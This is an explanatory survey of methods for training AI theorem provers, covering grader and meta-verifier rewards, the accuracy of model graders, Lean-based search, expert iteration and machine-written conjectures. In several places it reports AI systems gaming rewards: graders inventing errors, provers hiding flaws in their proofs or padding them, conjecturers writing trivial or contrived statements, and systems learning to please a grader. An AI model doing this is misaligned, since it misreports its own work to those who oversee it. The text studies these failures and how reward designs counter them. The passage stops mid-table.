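The team collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs and had an earlier model write and refine solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader had to list the problems it found in a proof and then give a score. If the experts' score was s and the grader's was s′, it earned

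1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its output followed the required format.

This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof fails because of a division by zero in the last line. A grader that gives it 0 for an imaginary mistake in the first line earns full marks. So the experts also scored the grader's written analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these scores. It judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the grade. The developers then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so invented mistakes no longer paid. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. (The meta-verifier measured this quality itself, after the grader had trained to please it, so the true improvement may be smaller.)

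Next, the team trained the prover. Provers are poor judges of their own work. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of proofs graded by people, models admitted that they could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and a single model, o3, accounted for all but five of the admissions. DeepSeek's prover therefore had to follow each proof with an assessment of it. The proof's grade counted for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. If the meta-verifier gives the assessment full marks whenever it is honest, the rewards are as follows:

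| Proof | Prover's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | Minor gaps | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | Complete | At most 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | Fatal flaw | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | Complete | 0 |

The prover always earns a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and the highest reward for fixing it. This encourages it to look for mistakes before it submits its answer.

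As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the grader needed new training examples. Labeling them by hand was slow, so the team instead ran the grader many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier review every analysis that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof got a 1. The team sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and the team reports that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

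If the grader misses a certain kind of mistake every time, the procedure gives proofs with that mistake a 1, and the next grader learns to accept them as correct. More runs help only with mistakes that the grader catches occasionally.

For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs using these analyses, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, and four at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and for the others it could usually identify the real gap in the proof.

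This is good evidence that a loop with a trained grader can produce real proofs, because people did the final grading. DeepSeek's model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category on a set of 91 easier problems. That result is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own grader did the scoring, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to score well with it.

### How accurate model graders are

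Several teams tested model graders in 2026. The results depended heavily on whether the grader had a reference solution and on what it had to decide.

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave AI graders a reference solution and asked them whether olympiad proofs should pass. On 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with human graders 85.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, agreed 87.5% of the time at about a hundredth of the cost, but the difference in agreement is too small to show which is better. Both figures should be compared with the 71.5% agreement that would result from failing every proof. Grayzel also combined three cheap graders on the full set of 1,000 proofs. When all three had to pass a proof, the panel recognized 78% of the good proofs, and 85.5% of its passes were right. Requiring only two votes raised the share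 of good proofs recognized to 91% but lowered the share of passes that were right to 74%.

Without a reference solution, the grader more or less has to solve the problem itself. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) measured balanced accuracy on olympiad proofs, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6% for a small Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3% because the model began to reject correct proofs.

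Naik and colleagues also looked at how graders miss errors. A grader sometimes repeats the flawed step and approves it, and sometimes fills a gap in the proof without mentioning it, much as GPT-6 Astra silently corrected a factorization when Bastounis and colleagues asked it for a translation. One of their prompts uses this second tendency by instructing the grader to repair the proof, then fail it if the repair was more than trivial. Combining 12 readings under varied prompts and requiring eight votes to pass raised the small Qwen model's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the benchmarks.

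Partial credit is harder to assign. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted subtle errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and asked for grades from 0 to 7. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical grades and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two human experts reached 0.76. Models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. The set has only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little, but the drop without the reference solution and marking scheme is large.

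Model graders can be too generous or too harsh with university-level proofs. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 model-written proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model grader overall, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of them and also rejected 12.3% of the proofs that the experts had passed. Graders were too generous in combinatorics, where a proof can look rigorous and still be wrong. In complex analysis, some were too harsh because they penalized proofs for omitting routine steps that experts leave out. The grader in *LemmaBench* (2026) similarly rejected proofs of research-level lemmas over imprecisions that a mathematician would ignore.

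Putting some of these rates into the formula gives the share of kept proofs that would be correct:

| Grader | t | f | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayzel's panel, all three votes | 0.78 | 0.07 | 92% | 37% | 10% |
| Grayzel's panel, two votes | 0.91 | 0.16 | 85% | 23% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, from Gonzalez and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.40 | 69% | 10% | 2% |

The values of f for the panel follow from Grayzel's figures and the 34% of proofs that people passed. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the graders. But they show that a panel whose passes are 85% right on a benchmark would fill a training set mostly with wrong proofs if only one attempt in 20 were correct. The table assumes that f stays the same on harder problems, which is probably optimistic. However, the best models of late 2026 are newer than all of these graders and may well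 do better.

A developer can't measure f once and then rely on it. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) used an automatic grader whose scores had a correlation of 0.93 with human ones, but the grader could be less accurate on AI-written proofs. People also graded some complete runs. The paper suggests that a gap between the two sets of grades may mean the system has learned to get high scores from the grader rather than to solve the problem. In a training loop, the prover changes every round, so the developer needs to repeat the comparison.

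### Reach and certainty

The usual argument for proofs in ordinary language is that they can cover more mathematics. Nearly all mathematics is written this way, and a prover that writes this way doesn't need someone to add the right definitions to Mathlib first.

This advantage has mostly disappeared in contest mathematics. AlphaProof needed days of computing to solve three problems at the 2024 IMO. In 2026, the *h1* system proved all 12 problems of a Putnam competition in Lean for about $7 each. Outside contests, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists theorems with computer-checked proofs, including the four-color theorem, the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres, and Fermat's Last Theorem. *FrontierMath Erdős* uses formal proofs for open problems because the format requires only that someone can state the conjecture in Lean.

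In research mathematics the coverage is still patchy. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The three papers retracted by mid-November, all over a sign error, had no Lean code. But "comes with Lean code" is a weaker claim than it sounds. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, and the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. (OpenAI never claimed otherwise, as Xena points out.)

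Experts have to read the rest, which is far too slow for a loop. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes one evaluation that took thirty referees to review 39 submissions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), on the MathArena evaluation platform, calls checking model-written proofs one of the main bottlenecks in using language models for research. Its BrokenArXiv test avoids this bottleneck by asking models to prove statements already known to be false. Any claimed proof must then be wrong, so the grader only has to detect whether the model claimed one. The grader agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses. The test measures how often models claim to have proved false statements, but it can't certify a proof of a true statement.

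The formula suggests when to use a model grader and when to use Lean. When a prover already gets half of its attempts right, a strict model grader keeps the training set fairly clean, and the loop can use problems that nobody has translated into Lean. When only one attempt in a hundred is right, most of the proofs that even a good grader accepts are wrong, so Lean's certainty is worth the effort of writing a formal statement. Written reasoning is still useful there for guiding the formal proof, since Lean will reject any errors it introduces.

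## Attempting proofs and retraining on those that pass

Once a developer has a set of problems and a checker, the prover can start attempting proofs. A prover for Lean can write one tactic at a time, reading Lean's output before choosing the next, or it can submit a complete proof. The developer then has to choose which accepted proofs to train on, because some are much more useful than others.

### One tactic at a time

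AlphaProof writes one tactic at a time. Here is a small theorem that takes three:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The theorem is that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. At the start, Lean displays the hypothesis `h` and the goal `Q ∧ P`. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into `Q` and `P`, and the prover has to close both. It closes `Q` with the second half of `h` and `P` with the first.

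On a hard theorem there are many possible tactics at every point and most of them lead nowhere, so AlphaProof runs a tree search. Hubert and colleagues trained a network with 3 billion parameters that takes Lean's display as input. It outputs candidate tactics and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof needs. The search runs the candidates in Lean, discards any that cause errors, merges any that lead to the same position, and continues from the new positions. To decide which tactic to follow next, it gives each one a score:

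γᵀ⁻¹ + c × prior × √N / (n + 1).

Here T is the estimated number of tactics still needed, counting this one, and γ is a constant below 1. The prior is the probability that the network gives the tactic, after a small adjustment. n is the number of times the search has followed this tactic, N is the total for all tactics at this position, and c sets how much the search explores. A tactic therefore scores well if it seems to lead to a short proof or if the search has rarely followed it. If two tactics have the same T but priors of 0.5 and 0.1, the search favors the first to begin with. After it has followed the first tactic nine times and the second never, the prior divided by n + 1 is 0.05 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the search switches to the second.

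When a tactic splits the goal into parts, the search prioritizes the part that looks hardest. The proof needs every part, so if one can't be proved, work on the others is wasted.

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, which favors short proofs, but when a tactic splits a theorem into parts, only the longest branch counts. If the parts need three and seven more tactics, the proof's length is 8. If another tactic splits the same theorem into parts that need five each, the length is 6, although both proofs contain 11 tactics. This gives AlphaProof an incentive to split theorems into parts of similar difficulty.

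Because proof search has no opponent, AlphaProof never has to commit to a tactic. It can keep its whole search tree until it finds a proof or runs out of budget.

The proofs a search finds depend partly on how it chooses which partial proof to extend. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of choosing for an earlier prover. When the search extended the partial proof to which the model assigned the highest probability, the proofs it found had an average length of 1.66. When the search was guided by a critic, trained on pairs of positions to rank the one nearer to a finished proof higher, the average rose to 4.44.

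### Whole proofs and repairs

A whole-proof prover reads the statement and writes everything after `by` in one go, and Lean compiles the result once. Dong and Ma's prover works this way, with 32 attempts per statement and at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. The attempts are independent, so a developer can run thousands at the same time and has no search tree to manage. But the model writes the tenth line without being shown which goals the first nine have left open, and a single wrong lemma name is enough to make the proof fail.

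*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) argues that step-by-step provers call Lean too often and whole-proof provers call it too rarely. Its own prover submits one lemma at a time to Lean.

Another compromise is to let a whole-proof model repair its mistakes. In *OProver* (David Ma, Kaijing Ma and colleagues, 2026), a model that fails gets the statement again, along with its failed proof, Lean's error messages and some verified proofs of similar theorems. It then writes a new version. It doesn't see any earlier attempts, which keeps the input short. Many provers do something like this when they take a test, but OProver also does it during training:

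1. The prover attempts a pool of theorems, with several rounds of repair for each attempt.
2. New verified proofs go into the training data and into the memory from which the prover retrieves examples.
3. The developers train the model on individual repairs. The input is everything the prover saw in that round, and the output is its next attempt.
4. They apply reinforcement learning to theorems that the prover solves only some of the time, and start again.

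Failed proofs therefore do enter this loop, but only as input. The model trains to write the repair and not the mistake.

The repairs also have to be recent. *Compile to Compress* (2026), which trains a prover in a similar way, notes that a prover's failures change once it starts to refine its proofs. Some kinds of error appear only after an earlier repair, so a fixed collection of old failures would not contain them.

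The smaller OProver model, with 8 billion parameters, began at 79.5% on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. Three rounds of the loop raised its score to 86.2%, then 87.0%, then 91.8%. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, went from 84.7% to 88.1% and then 93.3% in two rounds. The loop improved both models, but these figures can't separate the effect of better data from that of more training.

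The evidence for repair itself is better. Without it, the larger model's score fell from 93.3% to 88.4% on miniF2F and from 11.3% to 7.0% on PutnamBench, a set of 672 Putnam problems in Lean. That comparison is a little unfair because repair rounds use more computing, but the OProver team also held the total number of proofs fixed and varied how many went to repairs and how many to fresh starts. With all but the smallest budgets, 16 rounds of repair gave the best results on four of the five benchmarks. Eight rounds were better on PutnamBench, the hardest. With 256 proofs per problem, 32 fresh starts with eight rounds each solved 11.3% of it, and 16 starts with 16 rounds each solved 10.7%, a gap of only about four problems. It seems better to start again more often when a single chain of repairs rarely succeeds.

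### Why reinforcement learning reduces to training on accepted proofs

The basic reinforcement learning rule, called REINFORCE, adjusts the model in the direction that most increases its expected reward. For one problem, write π(y) for the probability that the prover writes attempt y, and r(y) for the reward. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible attempts. If the reward is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise, J is just the pass rate.

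Changing the model changes π but not r, because the checker stays the same. The direction of steepest increase is therefore

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).

Nobody can compute this sum, since there are far too many possible attempts. But ∇ log π(y) equals ∇π(y) / π(y), so ∇π(y) can be replaced with π(y) ∇ log π(y):

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y).

This is the formula from STaR, an average over the prover's own attempts, and a sample of k attempts gives an estimate of it:

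(1/k) × [r(y₁) ∇ log π(y₁) + ⋯ + r(yₖ) ∇ log π(yₖ)].

Failed attempts contribute nothing to the REINFORCE gradient, and each accepted proof y contributes ∇ log π(y), the direction that makes y more likely. Ordinary training on a collection of texts uses the same direction for each text, so one step of REINFORCE is one step of ordinary training on the accepted proofs. This equivalence is exact only when the current model generated the attempts. Expert iteration usually takes many steps on the same batch, so the later steps train on proofs from an outdated version of the model.

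The derivation also shows that each problem counts in proportion to its number of accepted proofs. If the prover solves problem A on four of eight attempts and problem B on one, A has four times as many terms in the update. Dong and Ma correct for this by dividing each proof's weight by the number of accepted proofs of the same statement. The average of ∇ log π(y) over accepted attempts estimates ∇J / J, which equals ∇ log J, so doubling a pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8.

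Many developers use a variant that first subtracts the average reward of all attempts at a problem from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts get 0.75 and the failed ones get −0.25, and training makes the failed attempts less likely. Subtracting the average makes the gradient estimate less noisy and, on average, doesn't change its direction. But if all eight attempts fail, every adjusted reward is 0, and the problem still has no influence on training.

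Comparing a model's attempts within a group doesn't always work better than simpler methods. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter prover three ways on 3,323 theorems. Plain REINFORCE, restricted to problems with a pass rate of at most one half, solved the most theorems, and a form of expert iteration came close behind. CISPO, which uses group comparisons, came last because the model's outputs lost their randomness too quickly. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a much stronger prover trained with CISPO, so the ranking probably depends on the setup.

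All these methods give every line of an accepted proof the same credit, whether or not it helped. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) instead uses Lean's responses to give credit to individual tactics. This raised the miniF2F score of Dong and Ma's prover by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points when only the final result counted. The difference is about three of the 244 problems.

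### Which proofs to train on

A developer can train on every accepted proof, but many developers are more selective. A common filter removes problems that are too easy, because otherwise their proofs would dominate the training set, as in the toy round of 1,000 theorems. Dong and Ma discard proofs of statements that the prover solves at least half the time. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, use a problem for reinforcement learning only if between one and five of eight attempts succeed. The chance that a problem passes this test depends on its pass rate:

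| Pass rate | Chance of one to five successes in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 4% |
| 0.99 | Less than 0.01% |

Solved problems can still be hard, and dropping them can be a mistake. Dong and Ma compared two versions of expert iteration. In the first, the prover attempted only statements it had never proved, and each round added so few proofs that consecutive models were nearly the same. In the second, which did better, the prover attempted every statement, and the developers kept at most 16 proofs of each.

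The limit of 16 also reduces repetition, as does removing identical proofs. Almost every accepted proof of n + 0 = n will be `rfl`, and a training set with 30 copies of it would mostly teach the prover to write `rfl`.

Developers also favor short proofs. Provers tend to pad their proofs with steps that do nothing, which Lean accepts as long as the proof is valid. Since training gives the padding as much credit as the argument, the next model will probably pad too. Dong and Ma multiply the weight of a proof of length L by e^(−0.001L), so a proof of length 1,000 counts for 37% as much as a very short one. In their Lean runs they also penalized proofs that were slow to check. In preliminary experiments without this penalty, checking the proofs had taken twice as long as writing them. Bailey and colleagues found that the tactic `try` often sent their prover into infinite loops, so they gave no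 reward to any proof that used it.

Wu and colleagues kept searching for shorter proofs of theorems they had already proved. Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, instead trained a small model to rewrite existing proofs. In one example, it reduced a proof of about a dozen lines to two automatic tactics. They point out that measures such as length do not establish that the new proofs are more useful for training provers. A proof that relies entirely on automatic tactics may well be less instructive than the longer original.

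Training usually still includes human proofs. In AlphaProof's main training loop, 10% of each batch came from Mathlib and 90% from proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof had found. The human proofs are probably there to stop the network from forgetting techniques that rarely appear in its own proofs. Dong and Ma worried about this kind of forgetting because their prover trained only on proofs from the last three rounds. Three rounds give the model more to learn from than one, and leaving out older rounds keeps the data close to what the current prover can do.

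To counter forgetting, they periodically went back to the model they had started from and retrained it on all the correct proofs found so far. They did this again at the end, using the proof-library data and all proofs of statements whose pass rate had been at most one quarter. Retraining on one fixed collection avoids the constant changes in data that can make training unstable over dozens of rounds.

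Surprisingly, Leang and colleagues did not use Lean to filter the proofs in their last stage of training. They used a model to write variants of known theorems, had their prover write one proof of each, and checked only that the proof referred to the right theorem. When they ran Lean on a random sample of 2,000 proofs, 87.8% were valid, so checking them all would have removed only about 12%. On hard problems, where perhaps one attempt in a thousand is correct, skipping the check would fill the training set with invalid proofs.

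### AlphaProof's main loop

Hubert and colleagues first trained AlphaProof's network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 individual steps from Mathlib's proofs. The second stage took only about 10 TPU-days. After that stage, the network could write Lean tactics and make a first guess at how long a proof would be.

In the main loop, a scheduler called the matchmaker hands out problems, many copies of the prover search for proofs, and a central learner updates the network from the results. The problems are the 80 million machine-translated statements and about 3,500 that people wrote.

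The scheduler gives priority to statements that AlphaProof has tried only a few times or not at all, and to those it has solved on only some recent attempts. It lowers the priority of statements that remain unsolved after many attempts. This is much like the filter for easy and impossible problems, except that the scheduler applies it before AlphaProof uses computing time on an attempt.

Each statement's search budget starts at a base amount, and each recent failure multiplies it, up to a cap. A larger budget can make a statement that the prover could not solve before occasionally solvable. The learner never trains on failed attempts, but they still influence training by changing which statements the prover works on next and for how long.

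The scheduler also randomly chooses whether AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove a statement. To disprove a statement, AlphaProof negates all of it, including its quantifiers and hypotheses. For example, the negation of "n² > n for every natural number n" is "n² ≤ n for some natural number n", which can be proved with n = 0. Negating only the inequality would give the wrong statement, "n² ≤ n for every natural number n".

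Choosing at random whether to prove or disprove a statement wastes some effort, since a true statement can't be disproved, but nobody knows in advance which statements are true. In the earlier project by Wu and colleagues, 3,195 of the 14,075 statements that the prover settled were false.

The main loop took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 chips for 20 days. That averages less than a minute and a half of one chip's time for each of the 80 million statements. The share of statements that AlphaProof had neither proved nor disproved fell steadily throughout.

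AlphaProof also improved on held-out problems. With two minutes of computing on one chip per problem, the final version solved 33.2% of the past IMO problems and 27.9% of the held-out Putnam problems. With 12 hours, or 360 times as much computing, it solved 43.7% and 39.4%. The trained network solved about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 search steps each, which earlier versions could not match even with vastly more steps. For each problem AlphaProof still could not solve, the team trained it further on variants of that problem.

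### Why the loop stalls on a fixed set of problems

If the list of problems never changes, the pass rate of an unsolved problem can rise only as a side effect of training on the others. This effect can be large at first, when there are many problems that the prover solves sometimes. But the prover soon masters those problems, and they stop being useful for training. If too few of the unsolved problems have become solvable by then, every problem has a pass rate close to 0 or 1, and the filter removes both kinds, as the table above shows.

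In an early large-scale example from 2024, Wu and colleagues used 21,364 CPU-days to search for proofs and disproofs of about 82,000 translated statements. They began with searches of at most 50 seconds and worked up to an hour per statement, retraining after each round. They settled 17.0% of the statements, but 98.5% of the CPU time went to statements they did not settle.

The solved problems took an average of 34 minutes each, while the unsolved ones had used 7.4 hours each when the project stopped. This gap is partly due to most problems leaving the queue once the prover had solved them. The trend among the solved problems is more informative. Over much of the range, the number of problems fell roughly exponentially as the search time per proof increased. If that trend continues, each extra hour of search per problem will solve fewer new problems than the hour before.

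Dong and Ma measured the stall more directly. Their prover made roughly 32 attempts at each of 79,000 unproved statements, or 2.5 million attempts in all, and found 131 correct proofs. Even if each proof was of a different statement, it solved less than 0.2% of them. They report that training on these proofs had almost no effect. They ran the prover in Isabelle with the most powerful automatic tactics switched off to save computing. It would probably have found more proofs with those tactics, so the figure isn't necessarily typical of other provers.

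Some of the unproved statements can't be proved. Dong and Ma examined 20 statements that their Lean prover had not solved and judged 13 of them unprovable. Sixteen of the 20 were accurate translations of the original problems, so at least nine of the unprovable statements came from problems that were themselves faulty, for example because an assumption was missing. From this small sample, they estimate that a perfect prover could prove between 38.7% and 68.5% of LeanWorkbook. Their system, with its conjecturer, had reached 28.5%.

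But faulty statements are only part of the explanation. Before comparing training methods, Bailey and colleagues had GPT-5 mini remove problems that looked impossible because of translation errors. Their best method without a conjecturer still left 1,346 of the 3,323 theorems unsolved after about 4 million attempts, or roughly 1,200 per theorem. When they added a conjecturer and ran it for 8 million attempts, the prover solved almost 10% of those 1,346, so at least that many were provable.

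### Open provers in 2026

Open provers, whose weights anyone can download, have improved enormously since Wu and colleagues' project. Their results on PutnamBench, which grew slightly over this period, show how much:

| Prover | Date | Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver, from Wu and colleagues | October 2024 | Tree search | 6 of 640 |
| STP, from Dong and Ma | 2025 | Whole proofs | 8 of 644 |
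| OProver-32B, from *OProver* | May 2026 | Whole proofs with repair | About 76 of 672 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B, from Leang and colleagues | June 2026 | Whole proofs | 93 of 672 |
| Leanstral 1.5, from Mistral AI | July 2026 | Agent | 587 of 672 |

In this table, an agent is a model that can edit files, run commands and consult Lean any number of times. Leanstral's developers trained it by reinforcement learning in two settings. In one, it had to prove or disprove a theorem and received Lean's feedback after each submission. In the other, it worked on a whole project of files, much as a programmer would.

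The systems in the table used very different amounts of computing, and Leanstral's results depend heavily on how much it uses. Its advantage is that it can make good use of very long attempts. With eight attempts per problem and at most 50,000 tokens per attempt, it solved 44 problems, fewer than Pythagoras-Prover. It solved 244 with the limit raised to 200,000 tokens, 493 with 1 million and 587 with 4 million.

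By comparison, reinforcement learning added little to Pythagoras-Prover. Leang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the verified proofs they had already trained it on. The test was also limited, because they made only one pass over the problems, with eight attempts at each.

In the strongest recent result, *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as an agent, a general open model that nobody had adapted to the task. It cost about $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts. The agent tests individual tactics in Lean before writing them into the file, which combines step-by-step proving with whole-proof writing. If a run fails, a new one starts from the saved file and the agent's notes. First runs solved 85.7% of the problems, and restarts solved the rest of the 670. Another open system, from NEAR AI, has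 proved all 672, after two of the statements were repaired.

This doesn't mean that self-improvement loops are unnecessary. Ganguly and colleagues did no training of their own, but DeepSeek may have used such a loop to build the model. Most Putnam problems are old, and the model may have seen their published solutions. Memory can't fully explain the results, though, because the system also proved five of the six problems from the 2026 IMO.

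Harder collections still leave room for progress. On StochBench, a set of 450 graduate-level statements about random processes, Eureka proved 354. It solved 111 of the 114 that use existing definitions, but only 243 of the 336 that involve objects Mathlib doesn't yet define. By contrast, Eureka can already solve 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which leaves only two unsolved problems for a training loop to attempt.

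## Generating new questions of useful difficulty

A fixed list of problems stops being useful once the prover either has mastered each problem or has no real chance of solving it. Developers can look for more problems, but these have to suit the prover's current ability, which keeps changing. Dong and Ma add that a fixed list limits what a prover can learn. Practice on high-school problems is unlikely to teach college-level techniques, and there are probably too few written statements of open problems to train on those instead. They point out that mathematicians work through far more exercises, variants and conjectures than they publish. A conjecturer can supply a prover with the same kind of material.

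The hard part of generating problems is deciding which ones should earn the conjecturer a reward, since even a short program can print sums forever. If the conjecturer were rewarded whenever the prover failed, it could write false statements, and if it were rewarded whenever the prover succeeded, it could write trivial ones such as 1 + 1 = 2. Developers therefore reward problems that the prover solves some of the time, which they identify by running the prover on them. This takes little extra computation, because the prover's successful attempts are also its training data.

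### How STP writes and selects conjectures

In Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), one language model both writes conjectures and tries to prove them. Before the loop began, they trained it to write conjectures on examples from libraries of human proofs. Each example consisted of a lemma and two later theorems from the same file whose proofs both use that lemma. The model read the lemma and the first theorem with its proof, and learned to write the second theorem. The prompt labels the first theorem "easy" and the second "hard", based only on their order in the file.

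Each round of the loop then has five steps:

1. Choose seeds. A seed is a statement that the prover has already proved, together with its proof and a lemma from that proof. For about half of the proofs, the system also adds a version with a trivial lemma, which leaves the conjecturer free to go in any direction.
2. Write conjectures. The model writes a new statement for each seed. The system keeps at most as many conjectures as there are unproved statements in the dataset.
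3. Attempt. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and each unproved statement, so about half of its effort goes to each group.
4. Select. Lean checks the attempts, and the system chooses which conjectures the conjecturer should learn from.
5. Retrain. The model trains on the accepted proofs and, in its other role, on the selected conjectures.

In one example, the seed theorem is that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. The conjecturer wrote a harder version, that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. You can prove both by expanding the power and using the fact that x isn't negative. In another example, the seed gives the sum of a geometric series starting from √5/4, and the conjecture replaces √5/4 with any number a between 0 and 1.

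In step 4, the conjecturer trains on a conjecture only if its pass rate is above 0 and at most 1/4, which means between one and eight successes in 32 attempts. Requiring at least one success removes false statements without anyone having to recognize them, because Lean never accepts a proof of one. The proof must also use the lemma from the seed, so that the conjecturer can't ignore its instructions.

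The third test is a filter against contrived statements. A conjecturer can make a problem look hard by making it long. The appendix to *STP* contains an example output that assumes a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. Half of its conclusion is that

1/(a + b + c)² + 1/(b + c + a)² + 1/(c + a + b)² ≥ 3/4.

Every denominator is 1, so this amounts to 3 ≥ 3/4. To discourage such statements, the system divides the length of the shortest accepted proof by the length of the conjecture. A long statement with a short proof gets a low ratio, and the system drops the lowest 20%.

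Because the cutoff is relative, the filter removes a fifth of the conjectures whether the batch is good or bad. It also misses short statements that are merely odd. In the final round, the conjecturer took the seed theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1 and produced the statement that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1. The remainder is always 0, so this is weaker than the seed theorem. Dong and Ma concede that nobody would put the statement in a dataset, but suggest that it may still help the model connect algebra with number theory.

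### Keeping the conjectures varied

If the reward depended only on each conjecture by itself, the conjecturer would do best to find one that scores well and repeat it. Dong and Ma saw something similar in early experiments, where after several rounds most conjectures were about algebraic manipulation, even when the seeds included number theory. This was partly because LeanWorkbook, their main training set, contains so many inequalities.

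To counter this, they allow no lemma to appear in more than a tenth of the seeds. Otherwise a few lemmas, such as the fact that squares are never negative, would dominate. They also give more weight to selected conjectures that resemble statements the prover has yet to prove. For each unproved statement, the system compares the model's internal representations to find the most similar selected conjecture, then increases that conjecture's weight, up to a cap.

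Suppose 100 of the 1,000 conjectures the system has selected are about number theory, as are 300 of the 1,000 unproved statements. Without reweighting, number theory would make up 10% of the conjecturer's training. If each unproved statement is matched with a conjecture on the same subject, reweighting raises this to 30%. Reweighting therefore shifts the overall mix of conjectures toward subjects that are still difficult for the prover, but generating problems for a particular theorem takes a different method.

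### What the conjectures achieved

The main Lean run lasted 48 rounds. The model wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, totaling 51.3 billion tokens. Writing the conjectures took very little of the computing because the model attempted more than 60 proofs per conjecture.

By the end, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, or about 25,000 statements, compared with 13.2% for Wu and colleagues' earlier expert iteration. The conjecturer doesn't account for all of this difference, because STP started from a different model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which had already trained on LeanWorkbook. A second run, in Isabelle, provides better evidence. Dong and Ma took saved copies of the model at different stages and continued the training with and without a conjecturer, using the same number of proof attempts per round. The version with the conjecturer proved statements faster from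 each starting point.

In the Isabelle run, the prover's success rate on the conjectures was at least 47%, but the conjectures can still be difficult, because one success in 32 attempts is enough to count. A conjecture with a pass rate of only 2% has a 48% chance of at least one success.

The gains carried over to problems outside LeanWorkbook. Dong and Ma did the final retraining of the Lean run twice, once with the proofs of conjectures and once without. With 128 attempts per problem, including those proofs raised the score on miniF2F from 58.3% to 61.2%, and on ProofNet, a set of college-level exercises, from 17.4% to 19.5%. The improvements are modest, and provers from 2026 score far higher on miniF2F. But the results suggest that training on proofs of even rather odd machine-written statements can improve a prover.

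### How hard a problem should be

STP's cutoff is one of several ways to reward difficulty. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, pay the conjecturer 1 − p for a problem with pass rate p, and nothing if the prover always fails or always succeeds. *R-Zero* (2025) rewards a conjecturer for the prover's uncertainty. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives the formula as 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, which is highest at p = 1/2. The three rules treat the same problems quite differently:

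| Rule | p = 0 | p = 1/8 | p = 1/2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
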